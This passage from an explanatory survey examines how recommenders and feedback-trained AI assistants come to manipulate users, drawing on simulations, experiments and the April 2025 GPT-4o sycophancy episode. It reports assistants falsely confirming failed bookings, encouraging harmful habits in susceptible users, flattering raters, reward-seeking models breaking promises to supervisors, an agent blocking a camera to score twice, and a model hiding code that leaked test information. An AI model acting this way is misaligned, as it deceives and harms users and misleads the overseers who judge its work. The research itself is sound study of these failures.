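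More data won't necessarily solve the problem. Schmit and Riquelme prove that, under some conditions, a site that relies on average ratings will mislead a constant share of its visitors forever. They suggest asking guests how their stay compared with their expectations. Guests of the worse hotel expected 8 points and got 8, so they would report no difference and the site would leave the hotel's score at 6. This method isn't available to a recommender that learns only from clicks.

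Models like these show which effects are possible, but not how large they are on a real platform. Dean and colleagues surveyed the mathematical models of recommenders and their users. They found that researchers had mostly used the models to anticipate or control effects on society, and they saw much more room for using them to monitor real systems.

Simulations can also help show whether a system was optimizing for the changes it caused, which the field experiments leave open. In the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users split into two groups even though nothing in the platform's objective rewarded the split.

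X's algorithm may have affected people in the same way. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in the algorithmic feed had received nearly five times as many likes, on average, as those in the chronological feed. An algorithm that favours popular posts could promote conservative activists because their posts get strong reactions, and users' opinions might then shift as a side effect. The same shift could occur if the company preferred such posts, or if the system had learned that people who follow activists come back more often. The system would be acting on an influence incentive only in the last case. An experiment that switches the algorithm on and off can't distinguish between these explanations, because it changes what people see without changing what the system is trained to achieve.

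## When does a learning system act on an incentive to change its users?

Researchers can compare simulated systems trained in different ways to test whether a system has learned to change its users for a higher score.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score.
- It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than by chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
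- A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Almost any model would score better on its final test if it had memorised the answers, but engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training. A news recommender's incentive to drive away its least predictable readers can likewise stay hidden if training only compares each prediction with the click that followed.

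A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the problem is too hard for it or because it is unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Two tests

In the supervised-learning test, a learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 in the next round.

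Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for each gives an average squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on it, but none on the first. It does better in the long run because it makes its own data easier to predict, although its prediction is a mistake within any one round. A learner passes the test if it keeps predicting 0.

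In the reinforcement-learning test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 off the next one, so a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. But training counts only the current reward, so the learner should defect. Cooperation is a failure because it means the learner is giving up current reward to improve its future circumstances, which its one-step horizon was supposed to prevent.

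Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast they learn. The loss and rewards stayed the same, but learners often failed when populations were large and the intervals between replacements were short.

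One reason is that the outer loop compares learners after several rounds. By then, a learner that has been cooperating is benefiting from its earlier cooperation, so the outer loop is more likely to copy it. When Krueger and colleagues instead used an outer loop that adjusted learners to raise their total reward over the interval, they saw failures only with intervals longer than one round.

Population-based training caused failures even with one-round intervals, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training method also responds to a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, which raises its current reward.

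They found some support for this in Q-learning, which here keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. With no outer loop and a one-step horizon, 10 of 30 learners ended up cooperating most of the time. When such a learner switches to defecting, it gets 0.5 once and then −0.5 on each further step, so the average for defecting falls until cooperating looks just as good. This result is fragile, because it required giving the learner an artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and starting it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always defected.

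Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner takes its place, and gains no advantage over the others. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although with only 10 learners and one-round intervals, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

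### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender learns to predict which article a reader will click, and uses its predictions to choose the top story. Readers who like the top story visit more often, and seeing a topic always increases a reader's interest in it, so every recommender changes its readers somewhat. The experiment tested whether population-based training, which here selected recommenders for accuracy, would make the change larger.

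The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of reader left.

An accurate recommender might change its readers more merely by showing them what they like, so it is fairer to compare equally accurate recommenders. Those that had gone through selection changed their readers less than ordinary ones did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could take advantage of the incentive. The results also depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each type of reader, and on the mix of readers changing faster than their interests. The simulation shows that the training method can matter even when the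 measure of success stays the same, but it can't show how much it matters on a real site.

Context swapping didn't work here because it requires the copies of the site to stay alike. They all began with the same readers, but each recommender changed the readers of the copy it was in, so a good recommendation in one copy could be a bad one in another. Swapping made it harder for ordinary recommenders to learn, and when combined with selection, it did not significantly reduce the changes in readers.

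### Recommenders that plan ahead

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system trained to maximise clicks over many steps, unlike the systems Krueger and colleagues studied, which were supposed to be short-sighted. They call it user tampering when such a system manipulates people's preferences to get more engagement later. In their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This precisely defines "acting on the incentive" without referring to intent, but researchers need a simulation to create a world where recommendations have no such effect.

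The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user begins with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

The recommender learned to start by showing left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the session, even though they rarely clicked on them, and left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, the kinds of articles they already liked.

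Suppose each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user raises that user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by 5 percentage points (an invented figure). Showing one loses 0.3 expected clicks at first, because the user clicks left-wing articles 40% of the time and right-wing articles only 10% of the time. It then gains 0.05 expected clicks on each later left-wing article, so it increases total clicks only if more than six such articles follow.

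Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a simple recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one. It got a similar number of clicks, so they find it worrying that training repeatedly arrived at the tampering policy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about three of the simple recommender's ten random recommendations would come from the opposing side and polarise the user too.

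The bigger limitation is that the polarising effect was built into the simulation. The effect is based on studies of social media users who saw opposing views, but is greatly simplified. In the simulation, a user's chance of clicking can nearly double within 30 recommendations, whereas people who spent one short session on the copy of YouTube barely changed their opinions. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and exploit such an effect if one exists.

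### When the user's standards change too

Recommenders usually treat clicks as a sign that people are getting what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider what happens when a system can change what people want, and with it their evaluation of the system. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has these parts:

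- s, the state of the outside world
- θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their evaluations
- a, the system's action
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person will next be in states s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), how a person in state θ evaluates what happened

T includes the person's preference dynamics, the law by which their preferences change. Standard reinforcement learning has only one reward function, R. Here there is one for each θ, so the same event can be good by a person's old standards and bad by their new ones, and a designer has to decide which to count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to adding up each moment's evaluation by the person as they are at that moment:

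- total = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … over H steps, where H is the horizon

In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step the system can either show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. Bob's original self evaluates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, while the conspiracy theorist evaluates it at +100. If the system shows them at every step, its total is

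- −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

If doing nothing scores 0, the system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. Over ten steps it scores 800 points. By Bob's original standards, the same ten steps would score −1,000.

Adding up these numbers assumes that the two versions of Bob use the same scale, which may not be true. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but a system that adds up clicks makes the same assumption. They also show that we can't tell from the mathematics whether the influence is wrong, because the same model describes Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has more energy. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and encourage Diana.

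Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons. It applies when a person starts with one set of standards, θ₀, and the system can permanently change it to another, θ₁. (Bob's case is slightly different, because his change wears off.) The number of possible states must be finite, and nothing can happen by chance. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the very long run. Theorem 1 states that if there is a policy π for which

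- r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε > 0

then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy with the highest total reward changes the person. Here s′ is the state of the world just after the change, and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never make it. In words, if the system can earn more per step on average from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, changing them will eventually pay.

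The reason is that the loss from making the change is fixed, while the benefit keeps growing. If the change loses 1,000 points and then brings in one extra point per step, the total gain exceeds the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be in any real case, or whether a given algorithm would find the policy. It also applies to changes that few people would mind, such as a music service gradually introducing a listener to jazz that they come to love.

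A longer horizon can be safer than a shorter one, as clickbait shows. Suppose a news article earns a site 5 points and a clickbait article earns 8, but a user who falls for clickbait becomes disillusioned and earns the site only 1 point per step afterwards. (Carroll and colleagues describe the same pattern, though these numbers are invented.) A system with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns 8 + 1 = 9 points, while two news articles earn 10.

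A system that looks at least two steps ahead and replans at every step will therefore never show clickbait. But if its planning stops at the end of a session, its best choice is still to show clickbait at the last step. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that longer horizons could also make it worthwhile for a system to encourage addiction, which takes longer to produce reward.

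Some kinds of influence score higher than leaving the person alone only at intermediate horizons. In another of the paper's examples, influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Leaving the person alone gains 1 point per step.

| Horizon in steps | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
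| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influencing users is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An engineer who lengthened the horizon from 5 steps to 10 to get rid of clickbait would create an incentive to influence users, which lengthening it to 20 would avoid.

### Longer horizons in deployed systems

Several companies have tested recommenders that count later rewards. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Pinterest that learns to maximise engagement over a whole session. In an A/B test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.8% over conventional recommendation. The Chinese video app Kuaishou gave a fifth of its users a system that optimises for long-term relationships between viewers and creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value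 of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the system raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also finds that training on a whole session's reward improves estimated long-term results. Those estimates come from past records and a model of how users respond, not from a live trial.

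These gains could come from changing users or from choosing a better sequence of videos, and engagement figures don't show which. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes a similar point about a live video recommender with a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Correcting for the imbalance in its logged data nearly tripled how often it put forward videos from outside the usual top ranks, and a further correction raised watch time by 0.85%. But the recommender's developers did not test whether it gained anything from its effect on users' later behaviour.

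The Pinterest system probably had little chance to learn how to change users' lasting tastes. Ben Ayed and colleagues trained it on simulated users, whose responses came from the company's existing model of immediate reactions. During a session, a simulated user's recent history changed while the profile of their general interests stayed fixed. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, keeping that profile fixed hides any incentive to change those interests. The incentive may not stay hidden if the company keeps updating the simulator with records of how real users responded to the new system.

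### Myopia as a safeguard

A myopic system, trained only to score well on the present step, has no reason to give up reward now for a user who will yield more reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *MONA*. In their analysis, an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a myopic one has an incentive to control only the current ones. They also tested the idea in a simple grid world where an agent was meant to score only once but could score twice by first blocking a camera. The agent learned this trick under ordinary training but not under myopic training.

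To let a myopic agent do useful long-term work, Farquhar and colleagues have an overseer judge in advance how much each action will help later, and add this judgement to the immediate reward. The agent then learns only plans that make sense to the overseer, so it misses good plans that the overseer would not have recognised. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025 because of this limitation.

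Myopia doesn't prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step, such as clickbait or a chatbot telling people what they want to hear. An agent trained with Farquhar and colleagues' method still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. A myopic system can also change people as a side effect, as the recommendations did on Pagan and colleagues' simulated platform.

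A one-step horizon can also fail as a safeguard if later outcomes affect the score. When Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer's approval depend on how actions had turned out, multi-step tricks could reappear. Many recommenders use scores of this kind. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender that picks only the next item, but scores each candidate by predicting on how many of the next 60 days the user will come back to it.

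Carroll and colleagues show that regular retraining can turn such a system into a long-horizon planner. For example, suppose a video service always picks the next video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. Sessions that start with a certain teaser last 8 minutes on average, and those that start with a comedy clip last 12, so the service shows the clip first. In its data, however, people who have seen the teaser watch a related series for 20 minutes, so it starts recommending the series to them. If some sessions still begin with the teaser, these now last 22 minutes, and after the next retraining the service shows the teaser first. Repeated retraining has produced a two-step plan, even though no single version of the model planned two steps ahead.

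If its predictions are accurate enough, this process converges to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the full period the score covers. Real systems may fall well short, because their predictions are imperfect, users change for other reasons, and companies often reorder recommendations to add variety.

Choosing between finished systems can also undo myopia, as population-based training did in the unit tests. Suppose a company gives two myopic recommenders to separate groups of users for three months and keeps the one that gets more clicks. A recommender that has made its users more inclined to click is more likely to be kept, even though neither was trained to change its users.

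The company could remove that advantage by testing each version on fresh samples of users, like those in Google's advertising experiments. But if it relied only on fresh samples, it would also miss the harm a version does to its users over time.

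## What happens when AI assistants and agents learn from their users' feedback?

A recommender picks from items that other people made, while an AI assistant writes its own messages and can adapt them to whoever is reading. Users give an assistant feedback when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, accept or reject a suggested line of code, or stop using the product. A company can turn any of these responses into a reward for training the next version.

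A simple way to train a model on feedback is to keep the replies that users approved and train the model to imitate them. Suppose half of an assistant's replies flatter the user, and users approve 70% of the flattering replies and 60% of the others. Of every 100 replies, users approve 35 flattering ones and 30 others, so flattering replies make up 54% of the new training data. If each new version flatters users as often as its training data does, and users keep approving replies at the same rates, the ratio of flattering to other replies grows by a sixth each round. After ten rounds, 82% of replies are flattering. The arithmetic is the same if users don't care about flattery and the flattering replies happen to be more accurate.

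A coding assistant that suggests the next few lines can learn from whether the programmer accepts them. Suppose it gets 2 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 1 for a rejected one and gets 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so the assistant should make one only when p is above one third. This teaches it not to interrupt with poor guesses. But it also gets 2 points for code with a hidden fault if the programmer accepts the code before finding the fault.

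An assistant can therefore raise its approval by helping users, but also by flattering them, hiding its failures, or talking them into something that improves their mood when they rate the assistant.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested which of these a language model would learn. They note that companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings, because the ratings are free, fit the aim of keeping customers happy and help an assistant adapt to each person.

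The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant to produce more replies like those in the thumbs-up group and fewer like those in the thumbs-down group, then collected new conversations with the retrained assistant. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

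| Setting | Situation | What users rated highly | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | a user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | support for the habit | to encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | a user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | replies that don't mention the failure | to report a successful booking, or to steer the user away from booking |
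| Advice | a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | the conversation after they try it and enjoy it | to leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | a user asks about a disputed topic | agreement | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In the booking setting, the user couldn't see the tool's error message. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, to question whether the user wanted to visit New York in such weather, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. A false confirmation gets a good rating because the user rates the assistant before finding out that the booking failed.

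The advice setting is the clearest case of an influence incentive, since the assistant scored higher by changing what the user did. These conversations had only two steps, so this took very little foresight. Conversations in the therapy and politics settings had only one step, so even a myopic system could have learned to flatter. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective.

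### Harm aimed at a few users

Most people who are trying to stop gambling would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were susceptible, meaning that they gave high ratings for encouragement. The assistant could read a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

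Some invented ratings show why this pays:

| Reply | Most users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 4 |
| Encouraging | 3 | 9 |

An assistant that is honest with everyone gets an average rating of 6.94, and one that encourages everyone gets 3.12. An assistant that encourages only the susceptible users gets 7.04. The company's average rating would rise by only 0.1, although the assistant had completely changed its behaviour towards one user in fifty.

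The assistant doesn't need to be certain that a user is susceptible. With these ratings, encouragement gains 5 points if the user is susceptible and loses 4 if not, so it raises the expected rating whenever the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds four ninths. In one follow-up experiment, half the users were susceptible, but all users opened the conversation the same way, so the assistant could tell them apart only by what they said next. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

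In another follow-up, the only clue to how a user would rate encouragement was their favourite colour. The assistant learned that people who liked red rewarded encouragement and people who liked blue did not, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. If so, removing sensitive details from user profiles would not be enough, because the assistant could use a harmless detail that happens to correlate with the ratings.

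Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. An assistant that learns from its own users has some information about the person who will judge its reply, which also makes it more useful to that person.

### Safeguards that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests of flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. The tests also mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour in models trained without the safety examples, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model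 scored the same as the original.

The researchers also used a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but not reliably. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter rarely caught. They had even told the filter that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

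Similar problems occur when developers penalise misbehaviour instead of filtering it out. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to cheat without being detected.

When Williams and colleagues let the trained assistant write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This justification may not reflect how the model arrived at the advice, since models' written reasoning is sometimes unreliable. But it means developers can't count on finding a plan to manipulate users in the model's reasoning.

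The experiments have obvious limits, since the users were simulated, the booking tool always failed, and users who tried something harmful always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues reply that a real assistant would need only a small minority of users to behave like the simulated ones. That is a fair point about the therapy setting, but it doesn't tell us how often real training data would contain enough such users for a model to learn from. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, about three times as many as Llama-3-8B. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people, by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions.

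### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model pleases people at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

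OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy, and the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. This is weaker evidence about user ratings than an experiment that changed only the ratings reward, but OpenAI knew the training details and had little reason to invent a fault in its own method.

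The update also did well in OpenAI's tests before the launch. The standard evaluations looked good, though none of the evaluations that could block a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' positive response. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

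The A/B test wasn't an independent check, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people like flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and a test based on their ratings then makes that model look better. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B test looks good.

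In this episode, OpenAI trained on ratings, got a more sycophantic model and saw users approve of it. The company didn't report whether the model changed anyone's beliefs or decisions during the few days it was in use.

### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read and classify the conversations. They looked for cases in which Claude might leave a person with false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a single conversation seldom shows what the person values or does afterwards.

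Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

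Users usually asked for the responses they got. In the most common pattern behind false beliefs, a user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user then used the reply to support a bigger claim. Other users asked Claude to judge whether their partner was abusive, or had it write every message they sent to someone they were dating. Asking for help with a difficult message is normal, and a conversation flagged for that reason may have only helped the person.

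Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained directly on these ratings would therefore tend to encourage such conversations.

In the few conversations where a user showed signs of actual harm, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had sent a message written by Claude and regretted it gave fewer thumbs-up than average, while people who had apparently come to believe something false gave more. This makes sense, because a person who regrets sending a message knows something went wrong, while a person with a false belief thinks Claude helped them see the truth. Users' ratings can discourage harm that users notice, but they reward a change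 in beliefs that also changes how the person judges the assistant, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

These comparisons don't prove that people preferred the harmful replies. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

Developers can train a preference model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward when training an assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, had Claude generate 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The share of its choices that were disempowering changed little as it chose from more answers.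 The preference model was therefore safer than raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it did little to discourage disempowering replies, and the prompts were artificial.

Moderate and severe cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. New Claude models came out shortly before the rise, but a new model can also change who uses the assistant, who leaves ratings and how people behave in conversation. Users may also have become more willing to share personal problems.

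### Which habits spread during training

Training on approval affects many habits at once, and researchers have begun to predict which ones will grow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics and gives a formula for a common type of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to the same prompt and learns from how their rewards compare:

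- gain in log-weight per batch = learning constant × share of replies with the habit × average advantage

The log-weight measures how strongly the model favours a habit. The advantage is how far above average replies with that habit score, in standardised units. If 10% of replies flatter the user, with an advantage of 0.5, the log-weight of flattery rises by 0.05 times the constant. If 1% of replies hide a failure, with an advantage of 1, the log-weight of hiding failures rises by 0.01 times the constant. Flattery's log-weight initially grows five times as fast, even though hiding failures has twice the advantage, because the model has ten times as many flattering replies to learn from. A rare habit can still take over later, since its share of replies grows during training.

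A habit can also spread without causing any reward, as in the example where flattering replies happened to be more accurate. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. The direction in which training moved a feature was associated with whether it tended to accompany correct or incorrect answers at the start, though the size and course of the change differed between features. An assistant that learns from approvals could similarly pick up a mannerism from its best answers, whether or not users like it.

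Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work in many environments. *Physics of RL* had proposed a similar hypothesis based on a toy mathematical model.

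Training on a wider variety of tasks makes specialised tricks less worthwhile, but it doesn't weaken the general strategy of working out what each task's grader rewards and then doing that. If 1,000 training attempts are split evenly across ten tasks, a trick that works on only one task gets 100 chances to earn reward, compared with ten chances if they are split across 100 tasks. The general strategy can earn reward in all 1,000 attempts either way.

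By the same reasoning, an assistant trained on feedback from a million different people gains more from working out what each person will approve of than from learning one set of tastes. Working out what each person needs is an equally general strategy and usually leads to the same reply. Users' approval can distinguish the two strategies only when people notice that they got what they liked instead of what they needed.

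### Learning what the grader wants

A model that seeks its grader's approval can look just like one that does what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the automatic grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that its style follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases.

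They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Results changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict between any two of users, leadership and the law, so later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described.

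Højmark and colleagues also tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

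In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under that condition would have thought it very trustworthy. A second test, about falsifying official reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues concluded that neither better learning of the documents nor longer reasoning in later versions explained the trend. On two of the four tests they describe in most detail, however, the increase was smaller and less certain. When they checked the method on models trained to please a particular party, it correctly identified those trained to please the grader or the leadership, but it was less reliable for the one trained to please users.

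The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), by a student on an AI safety course, reports that the experiment did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

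In these experiments the grader was an automatic program, and users were a separate party whose wishes the model could ignore. When a company trains an assistant on thumbs-up ratings, users are part of the grader. A reward-seeking assistant would then try to please them, which would help them only if they approved of what was good for them. The assistant in the therapy experiment learned to target susceptible users only after earning high ratings from them. A reward-seeker might need only to believe that a certain kind of person rewards flattery. Even if developers removed every example of successful flattery from its training data, it could still discover the incentive if it could work out from other information what such a person would approve of.

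### What agents add to recommenders

A recommender learns about people mostly from what they click, watch and follow. In conversation with an assistant, people explain their worries, describe their families and say what would change their minds. Some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged ran to more than 100 exchanges, and most of those involving false beliefs became more extreme as they went on. An assistant can answer each doubt as it comes up, whereas a recommender has to find an existing video that addresses it.

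Some assistants also remember earlier conversations, which saves people from repeating themselves but provides the kind of personal information that the simulated assistant used to choose its targets. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. An outsider using a single account would struggle to notice a change aimed at particular users, because each user sees only the replies written for them.

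A user can read an assistant's reply and disagree with it, but someone who asks an agent to book a flight or repair a program often sees only the agent's report of what it did. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions containing hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would later have to pass. A user who judged that work by the test results would have given it a good rating.

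Google's users learned to skip poor advertisements because they could see that they were poor. Someone who receives a false booking confirmation doesn't find out until they arrive at the airport, and by then the company may have trained a new version of the assistant on their thumbs-up. If this happens to enough people, they may start checking every booking before they rate it. A thumbs-up would then be better evidence of a real booking than it was when the company fitted its reward to the old ratings.

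## Can a structural model predict how people will respond to a new system?

A company would like to know how users will adapt to a new system before launching it. A model's predictions about this are hard to test because the company sees only how people behave under the system it launches, not how they would have behaved under the alternatives. Some researchers have therefore started with simulated economies, where they can run any policy and compare the forecast with the outcome.

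### Economies where the truth is known

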